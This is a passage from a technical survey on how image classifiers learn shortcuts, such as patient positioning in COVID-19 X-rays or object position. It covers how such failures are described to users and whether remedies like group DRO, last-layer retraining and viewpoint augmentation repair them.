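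Replacing the correlated set with the balanced one removes the correlation but also provides five times as many small dogs, so either change could explain an improvement in accuracy on small dogs. The uncorrelated set keeps the number of small dogs at 500 and the total at 10,000. If accuracy on small dogs rises with this set, the correlation was at least part of the cause, because the network has seen no more small dogs and far fewer small animals overall. If accuracy rises only with the balanced set, a coverage gap is the better explanation.

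*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* reports real results for the balanced comparison, though not for geometry. Its correlated set of chest X-rays had the same group sizes as the one in the table, with the patient's sex in place of size. Balancing the 10,000 images reduced the accuracy gap between a ResNet-50's best and worst groups from 41 percentage points to 12. With birds and backgrounds, where the rare groups had 100 images each, the gap fell from 24 points to 3. But balancing also increased the rare groups to five times their original size for the X-rays and 25 times for the birds, so these results cannot show how much of the improvement came from removing the correlation.

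Yang and colleagues separate spurious correlations from coverage gaps much as Wiles and colleagues do, and use the term attribute imbalance when some attribute values are rare in training. They write the probability of label $y$ for an image with core features $x_{\text{core}}$ and attribute $a$ as

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

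The middle factor is the attribute's influence. If we ignore the core features, small size gives "bird" a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 in the correlated set and "dog" a factor of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so it multiplies the odds of "bird" over "dog" by nine. In the uncorrelated set, both factors are 0.1/0.1 = 1, so small size favours neither label. Any remaining errors on small dogs must have another source, such as features that the network learned poorly from too few examples.

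This suggests a test that needs less computation, which is to refit only the network's last layer on balanced data, as Deep Feature Reweighting does. Yang and colleagues compared this with ordinary training across 12 collections of images and text. They measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. On average, refitting raised it by 8.1 points on data with mainly spurious correlations, left it unchanged with attribute imbalance, and lowered it by 0.4 points when attributes were missing from training. Balancing the data while the network learned its features raised it by 1.1 points with attribute imbalance. A large improvement from refitting the last layer therefore points to a shortcut. These results are averages over different collections, so they are only a rough guide for a single classifier.

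### Chest X-rays

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, combined several kinds of evidence to study a convolutional network they had trained in the same way as published systems for detecting COVID-19. The 408 positive X-rays came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the label perfectly. The network did well on new images from the same sources but lost half its performance on X-rays from Spain.

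The researchers first looked for other explanations. Simpler models showed the same drop in performance, so the network's complexity was not the cause. The labels in the Spanish data came from laboratory tests, so some X-rays labeled positive might show no sign of the disease. But the drop remained when the researchers counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

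Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the image edges, the shoulders and the side markers, which are letters that show the patient's left or right. DeGrave and colleagues then trained image generators to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The generators changed the brightness of the lungs, added or removed markers, and altered the borders. The classifier usually assigned the altered images to the new class, but this did not show which change mattered because the generators had made several at once.

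To test which features a network used to predict COVID-19 from X-rays, researchers edited one feature at a time. When they swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative X-ray, the predicted odds of COVID-19 moved towards the class in which each marker was more common, and they moved more than when random patches of the same size were swapped. Moving the collarbone region to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds. Because this edit changed only the position of the bones, it is direct evidence that the network used positioning, which a saliency map of the shoulders could not have provided.

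Side markers and patient positioning may be related. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* describes another COVID-19 prototype that relied heavily on the letter "R". One suggested reason is that patients with COVID-19 often lay face down, which made it more practical to put the marker on the detector. Newer machines or regional habits could also explain the link.

Testing at another hospital would not necessarily expose such a cue. DeGrave and colleagues found the same difference in positioning between positive and negative patients in the Spanish images, so the network could have used it to classify those images correctly too. They conclude that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of its performance. That is plausible, since half of the performance was lost on the Spanish images and positioning could explain some of the rest, but they did not measure how much.

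## How failures are explained to the people who use a classifier

After developers find a failure and test its cause, they have to explain it to people who weren't involved. A radiologist needs to know when to override the classifier, while another developer needs to know what to repair. The explanation may be a set of example images, a sentence, a rule over numerical features, or a range of positions or angles.

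### One failure in four forms

Suppose a classifier of kitchen appliances often labels a kettle "toaster" when the kettle is at the left of the picture. The test set has 1,000 photographs of kettles. In 100 of them, the centre of the kettle lies in the left fifth of the frame, and the classifier mislabels 42 of these. It mislabels 45 of the other 900, so the error rates are 42% and 5%. The table shows this invented failure in all four forms.

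| Form | What the reader receives | What the reader can predict |
|---|---|---|
| Example images | Twelve misclassified photographs of kettles | Errors on very similar photographs, although a reader might blame steel kettles or cluttered worktops |
| Sentence | "The classifier often mistakes a kettle near the left edge for a toaster." | The kind of picture and the wrong label, but not how often the error occurs or how close to the edge the kettle has to be |
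| Rule over features | "When feature 212 is below 0.4, the error rate rises from 9% to 30%." | The risk for any image that a program can process, but not from looking at a picture until someone works out what feature 212 responds to |
| Range | "The error rate is 42% when the kettle's centre is in the left 20% of the frame, and 5% elsewhere." | The risk for a new photograph, after measuring where the kettle is |

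A range of positions is the most exact way to explain this failure, but it works only when someone has measured the right factor. If the classifier fails only on small kettles at the left, a range of positions alone overstates the risk for large ones. A range would also be useless for the errors that Madan and colleagues found scattered across all camera positions. Example images can reveal a factor that nobody thought to measure, so they are worth including with any other form of explanation.

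### Matching errors to captions

Sentences are the easiest form to read, and several methods produce them automatically. Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, start from CLIP's embeddings of labelled images. For each class, they train a linear classifier to separate the images that the original model got right from those it got wrong. The weights of this second classifier form a direction $w$ in the embedding space, pointing from errors towards correct answers. Because CLIP embeds text in the same space, the method can score captions along that direction:

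$$\text{score}(c) = w \cdot \frac{c - r}{\lVert c - r \rVert} + b$$

Here $c$ is the embedding of a specific caption, such as "a photo of a cat on the grass", $r$ is the embedding of the general caption "a photo of a cat", and $b$ is a constant. Subtracting $r$ leaves what the specific caption adds. The caption with the lowest score becomes the description of the errors.

For example, let $r$ be (1, 0, 0), "on the grass" be (0.8, 0.6, 0) and "in a house" be (0.8, 0, 0.6). If $w$ is (0, −1, 0) and $b$ is zero, the captions score −0.95 and 0, so the method reports that the model fails on cats on the grass.

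To test the captions, Jain and colleagues used 20 broad classes, each made up of five narrower ones, and removed 75% of the training images of one narrow class in each. For example, they removed most of the beaver images from "aquatic mammals". The method then ranked five captions, one per narrow class. The correct caption came first for 80% of the broad classes and in the top two for 95%. Random ranking would have given 20% and 40%.

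The method can return only captions from a prepared list. In an experiment on small photographs, the list combined colours with phrases such as "in the snow" and "flying". The list had no words for left, right, rotation or size, so the method could not have described a failure that depended on them.

One result involved viewpoint. Among chest X-rays without effusion (fluid around the lungs), many that the method flagged as likely errors were taken with the beam passing from front to back, which is common when a patient is too ill to stand. Such images made up 38% of the class but 55% of the model's errors. The overall error rate was 12.6%, which implies a rate of about 18% for these images and 9% for the others. The researchers identified the cause from how the images looked and from the recorded view, without a caption. They suggest that the model may use the view as a sign of illness, but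 they did not test this by changing the view alone.

A caption can also fit the errors without describing a real weakness. *What could go wrong?* (Csurka, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) therefore counts a sentence as a description of a failure only if the model's average performance on all matching images is below its overall average by more than a chosen margin. The paper's methods divide images into easy and hard groups by the model's confidence, then compare each hard group with the most similar easy one.

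Subtracting the two groups' similarity scores for each sentence can favour irrelevant sentences. Suppose one sentence has a similarity of 0.30 to the hard group and 0.24 to the easy one, and another has 0.12 and 0.02. The second has the larger difference, but it describes neither group well. Csurka and colleagues deal with this by first discarding sentences that match the hard group poorly. Their methods also need a list of sentences in advance.

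### Asking a language model to compare images

A language model can write descriptions without such a list. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents VisDiff, a method in which a captioning model describes 20 images from each of two sets and GPT-4 proposes differences between the two groups of captions. CLIP then ranks the proposals by how well each one separates all the images in the two sets.

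Researchers tested VisDiff on 187 pairs of image sets with known differences. On the 50 hardest pairs, such as people practising yoga and people meditating in the mountains, its first proposal scored 61% and the best of its first five scored 80%. GPT-4 graded the answers and gave half a point for partial matches, so the share of exact matches may be lower. To explain a classifier's failures, a developer would use VisDiff to compare the images it misclassified with those it classified correctly, but a true difference between those sets may be unrelated to the cause of the errors.

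In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) refine the description of a group of images by looking for counterexamples. A language model first describes the group from the captions of 15 images inside it and five outside it. The program then finds the outside image that best fits the description and the inside image that fits it worst, adds both to the examples and has the model write a new description. In one illustration, the first description mentioned highways at night but not that they were empty, because captions mention cars only when cars are present. Comparison with a busy street supplied the missing detail.

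A language model can use captions to explain a geometric failure only if the captions mention the geometry. If every caption reads "a kettle on a worktop", the model can't infer that the misclassified kettles are on the left.

Medical records can provide words to describe a failure, though not always the right ones. Liu and colleagues looked for words that appeared more often in the records of misclassified X-rays than in those of correctly classified X-rays from the same class. For the failure on side views of the chest, the most distinctive word was "lateral", which names the view. In another experiment, where the planted failure affected frontal views, the word was "portable". Portable machines usually take X-rays from the front, but a reader who did not know this might blame the equipment.

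### Rules that a person has to name

*Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) explains failures with rules instead of sentences. Its method, Barlow, takes features from a separate network trained to withstand small deliberate changes to images, because such features are easier to visualise. For each class, Barlow selects the 20 features that are most informative about whether the examined model will be wrong, then fits a small decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions about those features.

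For each group $C$ at the end of a branch, the method computes the error rate and the error coverage, which is the share of all errors that fall in the group:

$$EC(C) = \frac{\text{errors in } C}{\text{all errors}}$$

The method ranks groups by error rate times coverage, because a group with a high error rate but little coverage may be too rare to matter.

A standard ResNet-50 misclassified 30.9% of purse photographs. When feature 1456 was below 0.3641, the error rate was 41.8%, and this group contained 64.1% of the errors. With about 1,300 purse images, that is roughly 257 errors among 615 images below the threshold and 144 among 685 above it, so the error rate above the threshold was 21.0%. The rate below the threshold was 11 percentage points higher than the rate for all purses, but 21 points higher than the rate above the threshold, so a reader needs to know which comparison a report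 uses.

A reader can't tell from the number 1456 what the feature detects, so a person names it by looking at the images in which it is strongest, heat maps of where it responds, and copies of the images altered to strengthen it. All three pointed to the buckle. The rule then becomes "the model often misses purses without a visible buckle". This is still only a correlation, since purses without a visible buckle may differ in other ways, such as which side was photographed.

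Singla and colleagues asked crowd workers to describe 1,200 features, with five workers for nearly every feature. For more than 800 features, the average ratings for ease and confidence were both above the midpoint of the scale. In a second study, 14 machine-learning practitioners each examined two classes. All could describe the features for at least one class, and ten could for both. Some had trouble when a feature combined two things, such as sky and wires. Neither study established whether the resulting descriptions led to correct predictions about the model.

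Barlow is better suited to explaining failures that involve a visible detail, such as a buckle, than failures that involve an object's position in the image. Each feature is an average over all positions in the image, so a kettle on the left and the same kettle on the right may give nearly equal values. A decision tree that used measured positions and angles would avoid this problem, and nobody would need to name the features.

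### Do people draw the right conclusions?

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people can correctly describe a model's failures from example images. They trained a ResNet-18 to detect objects in everyday photographs and chose five objects, including trains, giraffes and broccoli. Domino and PlaneSpot, two of the slice-discovery methods covered earlier, each produced 20 groups of images on which the model did badly. Another 20 groups contained random errors. Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 groups and wrote down where they thought the model failed, for a total of 180 hypotheses.

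The researchers then searched for other images that matched each hypothesis. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the object in general. They found enough images to check 136 hypotheses.

| Source of the images | Correct hypotheses | Average number of images, out of 20, that fitted the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
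| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Even with Domino, about a quarter of the hypotheses were wrong, and participants could not have identified the wrong ones by how well they fitted the images. Among Domino and PlaneSpot hypotheses that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% overall. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the methods select the misclassified images in a group even when the model does well on the rest of the group.

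Three people described each group of images from Domino and PlaneSpot. All three descriptions were equivalent for only 25% of the groups, and all three differed for 30%, so a developer who sends out a page of failing images should not expect the recipients to learn the same thing from it.

### Do descriptions improve decisions?

Even a correct description of a classifier's failures may not help someone who has to make a decision. For *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) recruited 225 people for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. In each task, one third of the participants worked alone, one third saw an AI's answers, and one third saw the answers along with descriptions of the AI's failures.

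The AI was simulated, so the researchers could control its mistakes. Each person judged 30 items. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary items, but on only two of the five items in one difficult group and one of the five in another. Participants in the third condition saw a warning on the ten difficult items, for example that the model was 20% accurate on that type of item.

People given descriptions were significantly more accurate than unaided people on reviews and birds, but not on satellite images, where unaided people already scored about 90%. They were not significantly more accurate overall in any task than people who saw only the AI's answers. The benefit was clearest for two similar kinds of woodpecker. People did worse on these birds when they saw the AI's answers without a warning, and the warning restored their accuracy.

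Warnings did not improve accuracy on the reviews that came with them. Cabrera and colleagues think participants knew the AI was probably wrong but could not judge the reviews on their own. They recommend short descriptions that people can act on and that cover only common or serious failures. Most people can act on a warning about kettles on the left, since they can recognise a kettle or move the camera.

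Mozannar and colleagues taught people about an AI's strengths and weaknesses before asking them to decide, with its help, whether blurred road photographs contained a traffic light. In each lesson, participants saw an example, learned whether they and the AI had been right, and then received a description of the wider group of images and advice on whether to use the AI's answer for that group. Each main condition had 50 participants, who each judged 20 images.

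| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% |
| People alone | 78.5% |
| People with the AI | 77.2% |
| People with the AI, after examples without descriptions | 80.4% |
| People with the AI, after full lessons | 82.6% |
| People with the AI, after full lessons and with advice on each image | 79.9% |

The full lessons raised accuracy by a statistically significant 5.4 percentage points over using the AI without lessons. It is less certain that the descriptions caused this gain, because the lessons without descriptions also used different groups of images, found by Domino, and the gap in accuracy between the two kinds of lesson was little more than its standard error. In a second task, answering multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5, lessons did not raise accuracy (74.4% with them and 75.0% without).

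None of these three studies was designed to test reports about position or angle. All three date from 2023, and newer language models may write better descriptions.

### When a report may confuse left with right

Automatic methods are particularly weak at describing geometric failures. Captions that differ only in "left" and "right" have nearly identical embeddings, which probably makes Domino's descriptions less reliable and could also mislead the method of Jain and colleagues. An irrelevant difference in wording could determine whether their method reports "a kettle on the left" or "a kettle on the right". This is an inference, because their experiments did not include left-right failures.

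The method might group the errors correctly but still name the wrong side, because an image embedding can contain a relation that caption matching misses. VisDiff may have the same problem, since CLIP ranks its proposals.

There is indirect evidence that such confusions carry over into other systems. *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (2023) describes a search for pairs of sentences that CLIP embeds too similarly. Image generators given these sentences got at least one picture wrong for 80% of the pairs, compared with 20% for pairs from a baseline that started with random captions. The experiment tested generated pictures, not descriptions of failures.

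A report that names the wrong side can be worse than no report, because someone who reads that the classifier fails on the right may move the kettle to the left, where the error rate is 42%.

Mirroring the photographs is a simple way to check whether the left position causes the errors. If it does, mirroring the failing images should lower their error rate to about 5%, and mirroring images with the kettle on the right should raise theirs. If the errors stay with the same photographs, something else in them is probably responsible. Developers can avoid the naming problem by measuring the object's position from a box around it and basing the explanation on that number. They also have to specify whose left they mean, because a patient's left side normally appears on the right of a chest X-ray.

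### Correcting a classifier through language

Language can also carry information from people back to the classifier. Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues, in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, presented at the 2026 CVPR computer vision conference, let experts write one description per class instead of marking every image. The method first computes a map of the pixels that raised the score of the class and divides the map into a few regions. A vision-language model, GPT-4o in the experiments, compares each region with the expert's description and judges whether it is relevant. The irrelevant regions form a mask, and the classifier trains further with the loss

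$$-\sum_n \log \hat{y}_{n,\text{correct}} + \lambda \sum_n \sum_i \left(A_{ni}\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{ni}} \sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk}\right)^2$$

The first term rewards correct answers. In the second, $A_{ni}$ is 1 if pixel $i$ of image $n$ lies in an irrelevant region and 0 otherwise, so the classifier is penalized whenever changing such a pixel would affect its output. The number $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. An optional third term limits the size of the weights.

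One test used handwritten digits with a grey patch in a random corner. The patch's shade matched the digit in training but not in testing. The researchers built masks for the 256 training images on which the classifier was most confident, because they expected shortcuts to produce confident answers. In their example, the classifier's map moved from the patch to the digit after the correction. Koebler and colleagues report that the method also reduced reliance on spurious features in real medical images.

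A mask can cover a patch or a hospital tag, but it can't hide a kettle's position without also hiding its shape. A mask therefore can't encode an expert's statement that a kettle may stand anywhere in the picture. For a location shortcut like this, the statement would be more useful as an instruction to collect or create pictures of kettles in other places.

### What a usable report contains

A report of a geometric failure has to give the configuration, the error rate, the comparison group, the suspected cause and how someone checked it. For the invented kettles, it could look like this:

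| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Configuration | The centre of the kettle lies in the left fifth of the frame, as the viewer sees it |
| Error rate | 42% (42 of 100 photographs); 35 of the 42 wrong answers were "toaster" |
| Comparison group | 5% (45 of 900) for kettles elsewhere in the frame, in the same test set |
| Suspected cause | A location shortcut: 80% of the appliances in the left fifth of the training photographs were toasters |
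| Check | In 200 new pairs of photographs, the error rate for the same kettles was 40% at the left and 6% in the centre. For toasters, it was 2% at the left and 8% in the centre. People recognised 98% of the kettles at the left |

The paired photographs keep the kettle and its surroundings as similar as possible, so they test the effect of position more directly than the original test set did. As in the crossed test of dogs and birds, the results for toasters and people suggest a shortcut rather than a coverage gap or an ambiguous view.

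A person using the classifier needs only the first three entries and an instruction, such as "centre the kettle" or "check the label by eye". The developer needs the last two entries to choose a repair. Both need to know which version of the classifier the report describes, because retraining can remove the failure or create a new one elsewhere in the frame.

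## Whether remedies for spurious correlations repair geometric failures

Researchers have published many remedies for spurious correlations, but they designed most of them with image backgrounds in mind. Positions and angles differ from backgrounds in ways that affect whether a remedy can work.

### Waterbirds and the worst group

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard test problem, Waterbirds, made by pasting photographs of birds onto scenes of land or water. The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background matches the bird in about 95% of the training images, and only 56 of the 4,795 show a waterbird on land. After ordinary training, a ResNet-50 was 97.3% accurate on average, but only 60.0% accurate on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

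Their remedy, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights, $n_g$ is the number of training images in group $g$, and $\ell$ is the loss on one image. Suppose one rule has a loss of 2 on the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.05 on every other image, while another has a loss of 0.1 on every image. Ordinary training favors the first rule because its average loss is lower (0.07 versus 0.10), while group DRO favors the second because its worst-group loss is lower (0.1 versus 2).

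The group DRO objective makes little difference once a network fits every training image, because the loss is then close to zero in all groups. Sagawa and colleagues therefore had to prevent a perfect fit, which they did with a penalty on large weights 10,000 times the usual strength. With this penalty, group DRO reached 84.6% accuracy on the worst group, while ordinary training reached 21.3%. Group DRO also needs a group label for every training image.

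### Retraining the last layer

The method of Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, needs far fewer group labels. This is the Deep Feature Reweighting that earlier sections mentioned. It has four steps:

1. Train the network in the ordinary way on all the training images, ignoring the groups.
2. Discard the last layer, which turns the network's features into class scores, and freeze the rest.
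3. Collect a small set of images with equal numbers from every group.
4. Train a new last layer on that set, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero.

The researchers repeated the last two steps with ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, but average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%.

This can work only if the frozen features already include the intended one. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by training a network on images in which the background always matched the bird. It scored 38.4% on the worst group, but 94% when they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey. A network trained only on birds against grey scored 95.5%, so the first network had learned the birds almost as well, even though its answers depended heavily on the background. Both networks started from ImageNet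 weights, which probably made birds easier to recognise.

Networks don't always learn the intended feature. On the stacked digits and vehicles, Kirichenko and colleagues could recover the vehicles accurately from the network's features when the digits matched the label 99% of the time, but not when they matched it every time. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, trained a ResNet-18 from scratch to tell cats from dogs in images with four planted shortcuts. Retraining the last layer on images with the shortcuts randomised gave a worst-group accuracy of 19.0%, while retraining the whole network gave 71.3%. With a pretrained network and photographs of birds, the accuracies were 95.7% and 98.2%. Some networks may also learn the intended feature but lose it in later layers. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, improved worst-group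 accuracy by training the new classifier on features from all the layers.

### Groups and features in geometric problems

Group DRO requires known groups, while last-layer retraining requires a small balanced dataset and a useful feature that the network has already learned. The table uses evidence from earlier sections to show how well each of the five geometric factors meets these conditions.

| Factor | Can a developer label the groups? | Do the features probably include the intended one? |
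|---|---|---|
| Position | Yes, from boxes around the objects | Usually in a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere; much less so in a fully connected one |
| Size | Yes, from the same boxes | Only partly for small objects, which have lost detail |
| Viewpoint | Seldom, because few collections record camera angles | Often not, for views missing from training |
| Arrangement of parts | Hardly, because ordinary photographs show no rearranged objects | Not in a BagNet, partly in a ResNet-50, largely in the best transformers |
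| Relations between objects | Yes, if annotators recorded them | Often in the patch features of CLIP-like models, less reliably in the final embedding |

Remedies for spurious correlations are most promising for a simple location shortcut, such as the one affecting kettles. The developer needs a few hundred pictures of kettles and toasters on both sides of the frame, and a pretrained network very likely has features for both appliances.

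Varying several factors also creates too many groups. Ten classes, nine positions, three sizes and eight orientations make 2,160 groups, and a training set the size of Waterbirds would have about two images in each. The worst group would then often be one with a mislabelled or blurry image. A group with no training images, as is usual for unfamiliar viewpoints, has no loss for group DRO to reduce. Refitting the last layer also did little for coverage gaps or for the hard images in Corner Cases.

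Whether a remedy can repair failures on relations depends largely on where the network loses the relational information. Many networks average their feature map over all positions before the last layer, and retraining the last layer can't restore a layout that averaging has removed. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) replaces this average with attention over the feature map and reports better results than last-layer retraining on all its datasets. The method benefits because intended and spurious features, such as a bird and its background, are easier to separate by location before averaging. It may help less with a location shortcut, such as a kettle's position, because the same pixels carry both the kettle's shape and its position.

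The network may also never have learned the relation. LaBonte and Muthukumar note that last-layer retraining assumes the network has learned both the shortcut and the intended feature, an assumption that has lacked theoretical support. In their proof, a strong shortcut keeps the network from learning a label that depends on two properties jointly, as "same" and "different" do, so reweighting the last layer would not help.

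### Repairing one shortcut can strengthen another

Waterbirds has a single planted shortcut. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built UrbanCars to study two at once. Each picture has a car in the centre and another object on its right. The classifier must distinguish urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, the background and the extra object each match the type of car 95% of the time, independently.

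The table shows how many percentage points a ResNet-50 lost on unusual combinations, relative to its accuracy on the usual mix of images.

| Method | Group labels cover | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nothing | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO | Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
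| Last-layer retraining | Background | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | Object | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | Both | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |

When the labels covered only one shortcut, both methods reduced the network's reliance on it and increased the reliance on the other. General-purpose augmentation could do the same. CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another, reduced the loss for unusual objects to 4.8 points but increased the loss for unusual backgrounds to 45.0.

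Alavi's analysis of a linear model explains the pattern. Give each feature a strength of log(*u*/(1 − *u*)), where *u* is how often it matches the label. The classifier is right on a group when this sum is positive:

$$M = s_{\text{intended}} + \sum_{\text{helpful}} s_j - \sum_{\text{misleading}} s_j$$

Suppose the car's shape is right 90% of the time, for a strength of 2.2, and each shortcut is right 95% of the time, for a strength of 2.9. If only the extra object is misleading, the sum is 2.2 + 2.9 − 2.9 = 2.2, and the classifier is right. If training has removed the background's influence, the sum is 2.2 − 2.9 = −0.7, and the classifier is wrong, because the background had been cancelling out the object. For the group where both cues mislead, the sum improves from −3.7 to −0.7. In this model, removing a shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy, even when it lowers accuracy in other groups,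 so a developer who tracks only the worst group would miss the damage.

Alavi found the same trade-off in photographs of birds with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Removing the influence of the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Removing the influence of the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. Removing both influences raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 98.2%.

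Newer methods do better on UrbanCars when they can address both shortcuts. Li and colleagues trained a separate last layer for each type of altered image and combined the layers. This cut the three losses to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points, but they had to know the types of shortcut in advance. Alavi's method, PEEL, edits a suspected cue, measures how much the model's scores change, and retrains on the edited images if the change is large. It reached a worst-group accuracy of 94.1% with exact edits. A related version that used edits from image generators reached only 72.0%, because many of the edits failed to change the cue.

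Large pretrained models also have this problem. In *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on CLIP's frozen embeddings of UrbanCars. Without any correction, worst-group accuracy was 38.7%. PRISM, a method that uses a language model to list likely biases and removes the matching directions from the embeddings, lowered it to 3.2%. Giving PRISM the true shortcuts raised it only to 17.7%. Mertia and colleagues instead looked for pairs of images from different classes with very similar embeddings. Nearly 95% of these pairs shared a background or an extra object, compared with 18% of all pairs. Without anyone naming the shortcuts, learning a linear map that moves these pairs apart raised worst-group accuracy to 81.2%.

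The UrbanCars experiments don't test geometry directly, because the car is always in the centre and the other object is always on the right. A repair for backgrounds could likewise make a classifier rely more on position, so developers should measure accuracy across object positions and sizes before and after the repair.

### Shifting, turning and searching for bad views

Another approach is to change the geometry during training. Randomly shifting the training images would remove the location shortcut from the stars and moons, because each shape would appear in every quarter, and nobody would need to label groups. Random zooms and rotations work similarly for size and in-plane rotation. But the background moves with the object, and no manipulation of a flat photograph can show a side of the object that the camera didn't capture, such as the underside of a bus.

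An equivariant network builds the transformation into its architecture, as convolution already does for shifts. Taco Cohen and Max Welling introduced a general version in 2016. For quarter turns, the network applies each filter in four rotated copies. Suppose the copies respond to an edge with 6, 0, −6 and 0. After the picture turns by 90°, the same values appear in shifted order, as 0, 6, 0 and −6. Later layers can use the order to determine the edge's orientation, or ignore orientation by taking the maximum, which is 6 in both cases. The network needs no rotated training images to learn this. On a pixel grid, though, this shift in order is exact only for quarter turns, and it doesn't extend to rotations out of the image plane.

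For turns in depth, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, trained classifiers on the views that they handled worst. The researchers first built a 3D model of each object from pictures taken from many sides, so that they could render any view. Training then solves

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{p_i} \Big[\mathbb{E}_{v \sim p_i}\, \ell\big(f_\theta(R_i(v)), y_i\big) + \lambda H(p_i)\Big]$$

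The inner step searches for a distribution $p_i$ of viewpoints $v$ from which the classifier has a high loss on the rendered view $R_i(v)$ of object $i$. The entropy $H$ rewards a wide spread of viewpoints, so the search does not settle on one bad angle. Each distribution is a mixture of 15 bell curves, because an object usually has several separate regions of bad views. The outer step trains the classifier on images rendered from viewpoints sampled from these distributions, mixed with ordinary photographs. Bad views were similar for different sofas, so the program sometimes reused viewpoints from another object of the same class.

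Ruan and colleagues used 1,000 objects from 100 classes and kept a tenth of them for validation. The table shows accuracy on photographs and on the worst rendered views.

| Added training images | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, worst views | ViT-B/16, photographs | ViT-B/16, worst views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 9.0% | 92.9% | 29.1% |
| Common views | 85.8% | 19.3% | 92.8% | 46.5% |
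| Random views | 85.8% | 33.5% | 92.8% | 67.3% |
| Worst views | 85.7% | 59.6% | 92.6% | 83.1% |

This worked much better than the earlier retraining on odd poses, which hardly helped with new objects. But the gains on real images were small. In videos of real objects, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 81.4% to 86.9% on cameras but only from 38.8% to 39.8% on chairs. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs with unusual viewpoints and poses, it rose from 35.9% to 37.4%. People seldom film an object from the angles that are hardest for a classifier, so these tests left less room for gains from handling viewpoints better. The classifier may also have learned something specific to rendered images.

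### When the label depends on the geometry

All these methods assume that the transformation leaves the label unchanged. Mirroring is a common augmentation for photographs, and a mirrored bird is still a bird. But in the Red-Green task, where the label says which block is on the left, mirroring makes the label wrong:

| Original picture | Its label | Mirrored picture | Label it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
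| Red left, green right | Red left | Green left, red right | Red left |
| Green left, red right | Green left | Red left, green right | Green left |

If the training program mirrors half the images at random, every arrangement appears equally often under both labels. A network using only the arrangement can then do no better than give each label a probability of 50%, for a loss of 0.69, no matter how many images it sees. Mirroring doesn't change the height of the blocks, which also predicted the label in the original training set, so height would be the only useful cue left. Mirroring helps a bird classifier, but it would make this network rely on the height shortcut.

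Alavi's theory includes this kind of mistake as a "false accept", an edit that changes the intended feature while keeping the old label. If the feature is right with probability *p* and a fraction δ of the training images are false accepts, it is right in the edited data with probability

$$p_\delta = p(1-\delta) + (1-p)\delta$$

At δ = 0.5 this equals 0.5 for any *p*, and the linear model gives the feature a weight of zero. Much lower rates can also cause failures. If the relation is almost always right and one remaining shortcut is right 95% of the time, the shortcut becomes more accurate than the relation once δ exceeds about 5%. Alavi's bird experiment uses flips and crops as examples of harmless edits, which is reasonable for birds but would be wrong for a task that distinguishes left from right.

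Swapping the labels whenever the program mirrors a picture makes the harmful augmentation produce correct examples. Captions need the same change. Swapping labels cannot fix an architecture that is invariant to mirroring, because such an architecture gives both pictures in a mirrored pair the same answer and so gets exactly one of them right.

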